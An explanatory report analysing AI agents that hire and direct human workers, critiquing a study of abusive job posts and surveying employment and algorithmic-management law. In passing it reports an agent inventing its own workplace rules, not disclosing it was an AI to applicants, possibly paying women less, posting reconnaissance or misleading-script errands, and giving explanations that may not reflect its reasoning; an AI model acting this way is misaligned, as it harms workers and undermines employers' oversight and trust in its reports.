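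| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining financial sites through someone's referral link |

Some of these are plainly abusive. One of the account-fraud posts offered up to 100 places, and one of the identity posts required a worker to be discreet while attending interviews and daily meetings under another person's profile. That identity post came through the ordinary website, so its author was probably human.

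The largest class is much weaker. Seven of its 12 posts came from an automated system that asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The class also includes the soft drink in Barcelona and a far more worrying post that asked workers to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person. Mehta and Deshkumar reply, in effect, that a worker sees only the immediate instruction and can't know what a harmless call is for. This is true, but the same reasoning would make almost any errand suspicious. Without the library calls, the total falls from 35 posts to 28.

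Both errands in the café case have relatives in the study. A's photographs resemble the reconnaissance posts. B's phone call resembles a scenario that Mehta and Deshkumar construct, in which an automated system gives workers a misleading script for calling an organisation. They present that scenario as an extension of the library calls, and did not find such a post. (Whether workers who don't know the purpose share any guilt is a question of criminal law.)

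The median price of $25 per worker covers every post on the site, abusive or not, except two joke listings priced around a million dollars. The abstract incorrectly presents it as the median for the six kinds of abuse. Four of those six classes have medians of $13 or less, so the typical abusive job probably paid less than $25. The $25 figure also mixes fixed fees with hourly rates.

### Problems with the count

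The six classes add up to 35 posts, or 11.6% of the sample. Two posts apparently belong to two classes each, so there may be 33 separate posts. But when Mehta and Deshkumar test whether simple screening could catch the abuse, they report that their rules found 51 true cases. They say they assigned every relevant post a class, so at least 16 cases are missing from the table.

The screening test used seven keyword and threshold rules to look for signs of abuse such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the site, or many places at a low price. Together they flagged 52 posts (17.2%), with one false positive. The rule about many low-priced places reportedly caught 34 abusive posts. But five of the 35 posts classified as abusive belong to classes in which no post offered more than one place, so that rule could have caught at most 30. Either the coders had a longer list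 of abusive posts than the one they published, or the test counted posts as abusive because a rule had flagged them.

Even with consistent numbers, the test would be too easy. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the posts and tested them on the same posts, so the labels could influence the rules. This is why filters are usually tested on new data. Mehta and Deshkumar say that labelling first prevents circularity because the rules couldn't influence the labels, but the coders rechecked two borderline posts after a rule caught them and relabelled them as abusive. The test also didn't count obvious spam as a false positive when a rule flagged it.

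YeckehZaare wrote keyword rules to detect what proof listings on the same site demanded, then checked them against human coders. The rules correctly flagged only 10.4% of the listings that asked for proof of identity. Fraudulent requests may use more distinctive language than requests for identification, but a customer who knows the rules can avoid the keywords. The February result supports only the modest claim that nobody seemed to be screening for even the crudest posts. That lack of screening would still reflect badly on the site, and it may affect whether a court would hold the marketplace responsible.

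The agreement between the coders is probably lower than stated too. Mehta and Deshkumar report a kappa of 0.86 for the first round of labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But they also report 24 disagreements in 303 posts. With that many, kappa cannot exceed about 0.84, and it would be roughly 0.72 if 51 posts were abusive. Even 0.72 is decent agreement, so the error casts more doubt on the arithmetic than on the labels.

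The paper has other numerical errors. Its text gives 50,953 applications, but a table gives 29,953. The table is probably right, because its figures for the three channels add up to that total. The paper also says the 14 jobs that required a worker on site were 8.3% of the sample, but 14 of 303 is 4.6%. The examples of abuse are still real, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "somewhere between a tenth and a sixth of posts".

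That range is lower than the figure Mehta and Deshkumar cite for an ordinary freelance site. Two studies from 2011 and 2012 found that roughly 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as bulk account creation, CAPTCHA solving and social media manipulation. The comparison is rough because the studies defined abuse differently and RentAHuman was two weeks old, but it doesn't support the idea that a marketplace for agents attracts more abuse than one for people.

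### Work without pay

It is unclear how many posts led to a hire. Mehta and Deshkumar say that 295 of the 303 posts, or 97.4%, were filled or partially filled, but this can't be right because their status table lists 168 posts as still open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 must be the number of places filled, out of 12,049. Even that is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives a fill rate of 0.8%, which would mean about 96 places. If 295 places were filled, there were still about 100 applications for each one.

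The study's most serious claim about workers is that customers obtain work and then disappear. One researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar add that 35 of the 37 posts marked "completed" showed no filled places, and conclude that customers exploit this systematically.

A single attempt can show that this is possible but not that it is common. The 35 posts have other possible explanations. A customer may have closed a post after changing their mind or hiring someone outside the site, or the counter may not have worked in the first fortnight. Rogers's experience doesn't help much either, because being ignored after applying is different from being ignored after doing the job. The later reports of users having trouble getting paid are more relevant, but they are few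 and lack detail.

The payment system leaves some workers unprotected, because escrow covers them only once the customer has accepted them. Some tasks, such as following an account, take less time than writing an application, so a worker can do the task first to stand out among a hundred applicants. A customer who gets a hundred new followers that way has no reason to accept anyone. The rule that silence counts as approval presumably doesn't help these workers, because it applies to work under an accepted application. They would first have to show that they had an agreement, and then find out who it was with.

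## Who is the worker's employer?

A worker who finds out who was behind a job still has to establish whether they were that party's employee or an independent contractor, meaning someone in business on their own account. Employees have legal protections that they can't sign away, whatever the listing said. A contractor is entitled to little beyond the agreed price.

### What depends on the answer

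The law firm Reed Smith's briefing *DOL proposes new rule on independent contractor classification* (2026) explains that US federal minimum wage and overtime rules cover employees but not contractors. Workers' compensation, which the states regulate, also mostly covers employees and not contractors. It pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of their lost wages even if nobody was careless, and the employer normally buys the insurance. Federal law against discrimination at work protects employees and job applicants, though a separate statute forbids race discrimination in contracts of any kind. An employer also withholds employees' income tax and pays half of their Social Security and Medicare contributions. A contractor whose profit reaches $400 a year pays both halves, about 15% of that profit.

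Which of these matters most depends on the job. Worker A earned $25 for about half an hour's work, which is above any American minimum wage, but needed injury cover. Someone who follows social media accounts for $1 each is unlikely to get hurt but may well earn less than the minimum wage.

### How courts tell employees from contractors

American courts have used an "economic reality" test for federal wage law since the 1940s. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024) bases the final decision on whether the worker depends economically on the employer for work or is in business for themself. The regulation kept the courts' practice of weighing all the circumstances without giving any factor a fixed weight.

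On November 19, 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a replacement for the 2024 regulation, which takes effect on January 22, 2027. The two "core" factors in the new rule are how much control the employer has over the work and whether the worker can make a profit or loss through their own initiative or investment. Skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production can also count. The 2024 regulation formally remains in effect until January, although the Department has stopped enforcing it, according to *Agency Update*, a note from the law firm Taft. The new rule doesn't change tax law or override state law. Courts can also disagree with it more freely because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended their duty to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

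California makes it much harder to classify a worker as a contractor. In *Dynamex* (2018), the state's supreme court held that a worker is an employee under the state's wage orders unless the hiring business proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and customarily runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Lawyers call this the ABC test. In 2020, a state law known as AB 5 extended the test to most Californian employment law, including workers' compensation.

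That November, voters exempted app-based drivers through Proposition 22, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2024. The drivers got some substitutes for employee protections, including accident insurance and guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on jobs. A separate exemption for referral agencies is closer to RentAHuman's business because the exemption explicitly lists errands. It covers the relationship between the agency and the worker if certain conditions are met, such as the worker being free to turn down clients.

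In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers", a British category between employee and contractor that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday but no protection from unfair dismissal. Uber's contracts described the drivers as independent businesses that dealt with passengers themselves. The court did not start from the contracts, because Parliament had created these rights to protect people from the stronger party, who usually writes the contract. It looked at what happened in practice. Uber set the fares and the terms, penalised drivers who declined too many trips, managed them through ratings, and kept drivers and passengers from dealing with each other beyond the ride.

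JURIST's commentary mentions two courts that reached the opposite conclusion. An Amsterdam appeal court did so for similar drivers in January 2026, and France's top court reversed its earlier position in 2025 after Uber adjusted its app. A company can apparently change its drivers' employment status by changing its software, which would be even easier with an agent that takes its standing instructions in plain language.

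### The European presumption

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires courts to presume that a person working through a digital labour platform is the platform's employee when the facts indicate direction and control. The burden of proving otherwise falls on the platform. Each country keeps its own definition of employment. For contracts already running on December 2, 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

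Member states had until that date to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. The main provisions of a Czech draft should take effect in January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

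Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. Germany's upper house had asked the government for a bill in September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Some further laws may not help workers. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026) reports that unions expect some governments to weaken existing protections.

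The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. Judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but that protection is much less certain than a statutory presumption. Hungary, where the Budapest sign-holder worked, is among the countries that are late in putting the directive into national law.

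### Does a site that lists jobs organise work?

The presumption applies only to a "digital labour platform". The European Union directive defines this as an electronic service, provided at a customer's request, that organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of what it does and involves automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. According to the preamble, organising work requires at least a significant role in matching workers with demand, and can include processing payments. A site that only advertises offers or displays available workers doesn't count.

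The job site Indeed, where Luna advertised its jobs, seems to fall outside the definition when it only carries an advert. RentAHuman, by contrast, also handles payments, messages and disputes. It sold workers verification with a promise of more visibility. That offer is probably the best evidence that it plays a role in matching, because otherwise the customer or its agent searches the profiles and chooses a worker. On these facts, RentAHuman more likely than not organises work.

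The requirement of automated systems is harder to apply because the most important automated decision, who gets the job, may be made by an agent that the marketplace doesn't run. The definition requires only that the service "involves the use of" such systems and doesn't specify who must operate them, so a worker could argue that a marketplace built for agents involves automated hiring. The marketplace could reply that the directive also obliges platforms to explain and oversee these systems, which makes sense only for software they control. The worker would have a simpler argument if the site's own software ranked profiles or suspended accounts, because the directive covers decisions about access to work and about accounts.

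Even then, the presumption may apply to the wrong party. It covers the worker's contract with the platform, and the marketplace could try to rebut it by showing that a customer's agent gave all the instructions. The directive has no matching presumption against the customer.

### Whose control is it?

The agent can't be the employer, but courts have already dealt with instructions that come from software. Uber's drivers got their trips, fares and warnings through an app, and judges treated all of this as control by Uber. By the same reasoning, an agent's instructions should count as those of the person or company that put it to work. This should hold even if the user never read the instructions, since that gave the worker no more freedom. The developer has a weaker connection to the job because it normally neither pays for the work nor receives the result.

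A second business can also be the worker's employer. Under US wage law, each joint employer is liable for all the wages owed. To decide whether a business is a joint employer, many federal courts start with four questions from *Bonnette* (1983): who can hire and fire, who supervises the work and the schedule, who sets the pay, and who keeps the employment records.

In the easiest arrangement, a company puts workers on its own payroll and lets an agent direct them, as Andon Labs does. The company is the employer under every test, and Luna's rota is legally the company's. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Stockholm café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, so putting an agent in charge doesn't seem to be a problem in itself if a company takes on the employer's duties. The recruitment site would not be a joint employer,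 because it has no say over the staff after they are hired.

By contrast, if a private user's agent pays someone $20 for a one-off errand, such as collecting a parcel, an American court would probably not find that the user employs the worker. The user is like an Uber passenger, who names the destination and pays for the trip but whom nobody considers the driver's employer. The worker can refuse the job, has no continuing relationship with the user and could hardly depend on a single $20 payment. The worker may not be running a business either, so neither half of the economic reality test fits well.

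JURIST's commentary argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment, but that seems too strong for a single errand. Someone who orders a birthday cake can dictate every word of the icing without employing the baker. The new US rule draws a similar line for truck drivers. *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that safety requirements and agreed deadlines generally don't count as an employer's control, while further restrictions on how drivers work may. An agent that asks for four photographs by midnight is specifying a result, but one that also tracks the worker's location and sends a new instruction every two minutes is supervising the work.

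The marketplace, RentAHuman, is also unlikely to be a joint employer of the parcel collector. It keeps records of the job and can presumably close an account, but the customer sets the price, chooses the worker and gives the instructions. The powers that made Uber responsible for its drivers are split here between the customer and the site, so perhaps neither has enough of them to be an employer.

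This gives marketplaces a reason not to protect workers. A site that set minimum prices, vetted instructions and removed careless customers would be better for workers, but it would look more like their employer. The US rule reduces this problem by discounting safety requirements, but minimum prices are still a form of control over pay.

A worker who does hundreds of small tasks for one agent has a stronger case for being an employee. In December 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a crowdworker in a similar position was an employee. He had completed 2,978 small orders for a crowdworking company in 11 months, photographing product displays in shops and petrol stations. The company didn't oblige him to accept any of them, but its rating system gave experienced workers access to more orders at once, which they needed to plan an efficient route. The court found that this induced him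 to keep working.

An agent could create the same pressure without anyone designing a rating system. If it keeps a record of who delivered good photographs and offers those people the next batch, they have a reason never to refuse. So the number of tasks matters less than how the agent distributes them. Five hundred people who each take one photograph are in much the same position as the parcel collector, but ten people who take 50 each, week after week, start to look like employees. Under California's test, it would also matter whether the company sells photographs or only uses them to check its own shelves, because selling them would make the photography part of its usual business.

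A company that sells the photographs might be a digital labour platform under the EU directive. It provides a service at its clients' request, the photographers' work is essential to that service, and its agent is an automated system that decides who gets the work. If the company also has a contract with each photographer, the presumption would apply to the party that gives the instructions. A company that wants the photographs for its own use is a harder case, since it looks more like a customer. But the preamble allows for platforms that receive the service themselves, so being the customer wouldn't be enough to exclude the company.

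RentAHuman would then be an intermediary between the company and the photographers. When platforms use intermediaries, the directive requires equal protection for the workers, including joint liability "where appropriate". German food delivery has a similar problem with subcontractors, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the upper house's proposal to make delivery platforms employ their workers directly. That works when one company clearly runs the service. In this case, a legislator would first have to decide whether the direct employer should be the marketplace or the company behind the agent.

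### Who pays for worker A's ankle?

The café owner bought only one errand, but bought it for a business, which could make a large difference in California. The owner could easily show that photographing a rival's yard is outside a café's usual business, and might show that A was free from control. But the owner would also have to prove that A had an established business doing that kind of work, and someone who picks up odd jobs through an app probably doesn't. Without that proof, A would be the café owner's employee, even if the marketplace qualified for the referral agency exemption. The café's workers' compensation insurer would pay for the treatment and part of the lost wages, and A would normally lose the right to sue the owner for negligence.

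Under a looser test based mainly on control, A would more likely be a contractor, because A did one job with their own phone. A's health insurance, if any, would pay for the treatment, and nobody would replace the lost earnings unless A could prove that someone had been careless. A could sue the rival over the broken step, but A was in the yard at night, presumably without permission, which weakens that claim. A could also sue the owner whose agent sent A there. In England, even an employee has to prove fault to get damages from an employer, though the law requires employers to insure against such claims.

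The EU directive would help A less than its presumption suggests. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, platforms must take preventive measures to protect the safety and health of "platform workers", but the directive uses that term only for people in an employment relationship. The presumption also doesn't apply in social security proceedings unless a country chooses to extend it, and many European countries pay for work accidents through social insurance. A could be treated as an employee for minimum wage purposes and still have to prove employment separately, without the presumption, to get accident benefits.

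### Should a $25 errand be employment?

The best reason to keep one-off errands out of employment law is the paperwork. Someone who wants a parcel collected would otherwise have to register as an employer, withhold tax and buy insurance, which could cost more than the errand. Most people would give up, and the worker would lose the $20. The directive's preamble acknowledges that platform work can make it easier to find work or earn extra income. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, welcomed the new federal rule for a related reason. It argues that companies can hire contractors with confidence if they know who counts as one, which keeps sole proprietors in business.

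Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026), in *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App Based Contractor Work*, emphasise the initiative and discretion of people who work through apps. This description fits someone who sets their own prices and chooses between customers, but it fits badly when an agent has already set the price, place, hour and number of photographs, and the worker decides only whether to apply.

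The reply is that small jobs add up. If the law treats each errand separately, a worker can do any number of them without becoming an employee, and an agent can easily divide a job into errands. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. They also cite the European Commission's estimate that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent.

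This argument is persuasive for the shelf photographers but less so for the parcel collector. The French figures concern people who do delivery work regularly, and there is little sign that many people work on RentAHuman that regularly. Employment law could reasonably exclude the parcel collector, provided that it counts repeated tasks for the same user together.

Injuries are different because a worker can fall on the first job, but injury cover doesn't have to depend on employment. Proposition 22 keeps drivers as contractors but requires companies to insure them against accidents, including at least $1 million for medical costs and lost income. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify the International Labour Organization's new treaty on platform work, which would set a minimum standard across countries. A marketplace that already takes the customer's money before the job starts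 could add an insurance premium to the price. The insurance would then pay for A's treatment without anyone having to prove who employed A.

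## What may software decide about a worker without a human?

Some of the rules on algorithmic management protect contractors as well as employees, so a worker can rely on them without first proving who the employer is. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. Ride-hailing companies managed drivers this way long before an AI agent ran a shop, and much of the research and the best-known court rulings are about those companies.

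### How apps manage drivers

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" and drew on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers. The apps offered a driver one trip at a time, allowed about 15 seconds to accept it, and didn't explain why that driver got it. They also tracked how many offers each driver accepted and how passengers rated them, and drivers whose acceptance rate or rating fell too low could lose their accounts. Some drivers switched the app off to avoid requests from certain areas.

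For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) followed Uber drivers' online forums for nine months and interviewed seven drivers. Drivers had to accept a trip without seeing the destination, so they could not tell whether it was worth the drive. Passengers did much of a supervisor's job by rating drivers, though they might not know what a low rating could do to a driver. The study is small, and it explains how this control works but can't show how many drivers objected to it.

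In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed research on many kinds of workplace and found that employers use algorithms to direct workers (by restricting and recommending what they do), to evaluate them (by recording and rating), and to discipline them (by replacing some and rewarding others). Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, does much of this.

The practice is now common outside ride-hailing. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD study by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Those figures include simple tools such as shift-planning software, so they don't show how many firms use software to discipline workers. Most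 managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable when a tool got something wrong. The survey didn't ask the workers themselves. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing literature that links algorithmic management to worse jobs, stress and health risks.

### When an agent writes its own rules

Uber's engineers and managers wrote the rules that its software applied. A driver might never see a rule, but the company could look it up, test it and change it for everyone at once. An AI agent can write a rule itself, as Luna did with its attendance policy, and then forget it or make exceptions.

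Luna also makes decisions that no rule covers. Barmann says the employee whom Andon Market later dismissed once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee went anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was watching the shop. A human manager might have given the same instructions. But an employer checking whether Luna treats everyone alike would have to read its conversations, because the handbook doesn't cover these decisions.

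This flexibility can help workers. Uber's drivers could not explain to the app that a child was ill, whereas Luna's staff can write to the agent, which may have been too willing to accept excuses. The main disadvantage is that an agent's reasons are harder to verify. If a fixed program blocks an account, an engineer can usually find the rule that triggered the block. A language model asked why it recommended a dismissal will write a plausible explanation, but that explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. The saved prompts and messages are better evidence because they at least show what information the agent had.

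### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A business that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Other articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

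Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that can show that a person really took part in the decision falls outside it.

Uber pointed to human involvement when drivers challenged the closure of their accounts. Its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team, who had to agree, then made the final decision, according to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case. The law firm De Clercq reports that a lower court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

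In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained what its employees contributed to those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, no examples or figures showed that the team in Kraków ever talked to a driver before making a temporary block permanent. The court found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

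The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened. All four cases had supposedly gone through the same two-person check, but the interview decided this one because it gave the reviewers a chance to get information that the software didn't have.

The court also decided a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers wanted to know about its "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how it allocated trips. The court treated these as automated decisions too, which extends Article 22 well beyond dismissals. Both companies argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court considered a complete refusal disproportionate. In the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) expected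 the judgments to have major consequences for the much-debated right to an explanation. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union ADCU.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a recommendation can itself count as the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an employer who nearly always follows an agent's recommendations can't escape Article 22 just by having a person sign off on them.

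### A fine of €825 million

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The fine was the second-largest under the GDPR. PPC Land reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems temporarily closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and permanently closed them for persistently low ratings, with no human involved. This was a more basic failure than in the 2023 case, where Uber could at least cite a risk team. Uber said it would appeal, and its spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Toby Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

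Reviewing deactivations afterwards probably wouldn't have spared Uber the fine. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a company blog post, explains that an appeal offers a remedy but doesn't automatically change how the original decision was made. A driver whose account reopens after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income because of a decision made by software.

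The fine also shows how slow this remedy is. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority CNIL, the case goes back to a complaint made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. A fine six years later does little for a driver who can't pay this month's rent, especially since the money goes to the state. A collective claim now before a Dutch court goes further than the regulator did. According to the text published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, the claimants argue that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without human intervention.

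### What the Platform Work Directive reserves for humans

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent don't apply to this rule. Contractors get the same protection as employees.

The directive adds duties before, during and after a decision:

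- A platform must tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which automated systems it uses, what kinds of decisions they make or support, and which factors count most. It must also give notice of changes that affect working conditions.
- At least every two years, it must evaluate how these systems affect the people who work through it. The people who oversee the systems need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
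- If it closes or restricts an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

An agent that writes its own rules would make the first duty hard to meet, because a platform can describe a fixed formula in advance but can't list the factors an agent will invent next month. The platform could confine the agent to rules a person has approved, or at least make it announce a new rule before using it. Either would make the agent more predictable for workers but remove some of the flexibility that made it useful.

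The directive's duties fall on the platform, which leaves a gap when the customer's agent makes the decision. If the directive covers RentAHuman, a person would have to decide whether to close worker A's account. But when the café owner's agent picks A and rejects 30 other applicants, the marketplace hasn't made that decision. The rejected applicants would have to turn to the GDPR, whose duties would normally fall on the café owner. A court would probably say that losing one $25 errand doesn't affect anyone significantly. If the same agent handed out most of the work in a town, repeated rejection would matter much more. The directive also does little yet for workers in the many countries that are late in adopting it.

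### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI for managing people as "high-risk". The category includes systems that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates, and systems that help decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor performance, or allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. Luna and Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, do several of these things, although only Mona is in the EU.

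Suppliers of such systems will have to manage the risks, build in activity logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, tell workers about a system before using it, and normally keep its logs for at least six months. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

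These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has barred employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also requires suppliers to design systems so that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. In Europe, an agent that interviewed applicants by phone would very likely have to tell them it was an AI, which Luna sometimes did not do.

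The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the supplier sets. That works for a program sold to screen CVs, but a general-purpose agent has no specific purpose until somebody gives it a goal. A business that uses such an agent to manage staff can take on the supplier's legal duties, including paperwork, which a small café would struggle to carry out. It is even less clear who has these duties if the café's owner asks only for higher profits and the agent then starts hiring and managing people. The owner could argue that they never chose that purpose, and the supplier could argue that its terms prohibited it. Regulators should settle this before December 2027, perhaps by requiring general-purpose agents to get a person's approval before they hire anyone.

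### California's rules

Andon Market is in San Francisco, so the EU's rules did not protect its staff. California has no general ban on dismissal by software, but two sets of 2025 regulations cover part of the subject.

The state's Civil Rights Council clarified that ordinary discrimination law applies when an employer uses an automated system to make a decision or help with one. Its rules took effect in October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Under the rules, an employer is liable for discrimination whether or not a human reviewed the decision. This could matter at Andon Market, since Barmann's article links to an earlier SFist story with a headline about the AI manager paying female employees less. With so few staff, a pay gap might have an innocent explanation, but the employer could not defend it by saying that the agent chose the wages.

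The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules are closer to Article 22. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal, will have to give notice, explain on request how they used it, and in some cases let people opt out. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" a human decision. A decision falls outside them only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. This test is much clearer than the word "solely" in the GDPR. But the rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million, so most shops and cafés are exempt.

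The "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, would have gone further. It would have banned employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and required a person to look at other evidence when an employer relied mainly on software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements covered even harmless tools and pointing to the privacy agency's rules. His objection to the notices was reasonable, given how many ordinary programs count as algorithmic management in the OECD survey. It was a weaker reason to reject the rule on dismissals, which would have applied to far fewer decisions. In February 2026, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, which also focused on human checks before workers lose their jobs because of software.

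### Who decided on the dismissal at Andon Market?

Under Californian law, Andon Labs probably didn't need a human to make the decision. Most employment in the state is "at will", so an employer can end it without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason isn't unlawful. But Californian courts sometimes treat the disciplinary steps in an employer's handbook as a binding promise, unless the handbook or a contract says otherwise. If Luna's handbook included a formal written warning as one of those steps and the employee never got one, the company might be liable for breaking that promise, even though no human wrote it.

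The European test depends on who really made the decision. Humans at Andon Labs prompted Luna, reviewed its recommendation and carried out the dismissal, and these three contributions deserve different weight.

Carrying out the dismissal proves very little. A person can deliver bad news without having had any influence on it.

The review is better evidence only if it could have changed the outcome. If the reviewers asked only whether the dismissal was illegal or unethical, the test co-founder Lukas Petersson described, they left Luna to judge whether it was deserved. A court following the Amsterdam ruling would want to know what the reviewers read, whether they spoke to the employee, and whether they had ever rejected one of Luna's recommendations.

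The dismissal looks like a human decision made with an AI's help. The strongest evidence is that Luna moved from a warning to dismissal only after a human manager told it about earlier offline conversations on the employee's performance (Corbeels, 2026, *AI-Informed Dismissal*). Humans knew things that Luna didn't, thought they mattered and used them to change the result. That is more than Uber could show for its three drivers, and it would probably satisfy California's definition too. People may also have given some earlier warnings in person, which could explain why Luna had no record of them.

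That conclusion doesn't necessarily make the process fair. At Andon Market, the software may have approved what the humans already thought, whereas people usually worry that a human will approve whatever the software recommends. An employer could keep prompting an agent until it recommends dismissal, then present the answer to the worker as an impartial assessment. Article 22 wouldn't protect the worker, because a human was thoroughly involved. The worker would need the whole exchange, including the first recommendation and every prompt that followed, because a log of only the final recommendation would be misleading.

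Hiring is a better example of software deciding alone. It's not clear that anyone at Andon Labs checked Luna's rejections. Mona reportedly hired its baristas autonomously in Stockholm, where the GDPR applies. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of the decisions Article 22 addresses. If nobody looked at Mona's rejections, the unsuccessful applicants may have had a stronger legal complaint than the employee whose dismissal made the news. They are also less likely to complain, since an applicant who hears nothing back has no reason to suspect that software made the decision.

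### Is human review a formality?

There are good reasons to doubt that a human check achieves much. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. Reviewers often fail to notice bad recommendations and sometimes override good ones. Worse, the promise of a human check can make it easier to adopt software that nobody should use. Green studied government policies, but a reviewer in a company faces the same difficulty and may have less time. Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

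An agent may make the problem worse. Uber's software sent its reviewers a fraud signal, which they were at least supposed to investigate. An agent can send a well-written case for dismissal, with dates and quotations from the handbook. A busy manager may take the quality of the writing as a sign that someone has already considered the other side. Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing, and a manager who overrules the agent may expect blame if the worker later causes trouble.

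The Uber cases show how to tell a real review from a token one. One sign is whether someone interviewed the worker before the decision. An interview is easy to arrange and hard to fake, because the worker can say whether it took place. Kaamel's post suggests other signs, such as whether reviewers see evidence in the worker's favour, have enough time and can reverse the decision themselves. An employer could also record how often reviewers disagree with the software. If they rarely disagree, the software may be right, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them. To help tell which, the employer could add a few cases with deliberate mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch.

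This reply is convincing for dismissals and account closures, which are rare enough for someone to spend an hour on each. It doesn't work for the thousands of small decisions an agent makes about who gets which task, because reviewing each one would cost more than the task pays. It makes more sense to check the overall pattern of those decisions, as the directive requires every two years, and to let workers challenge the ones that hurt them.

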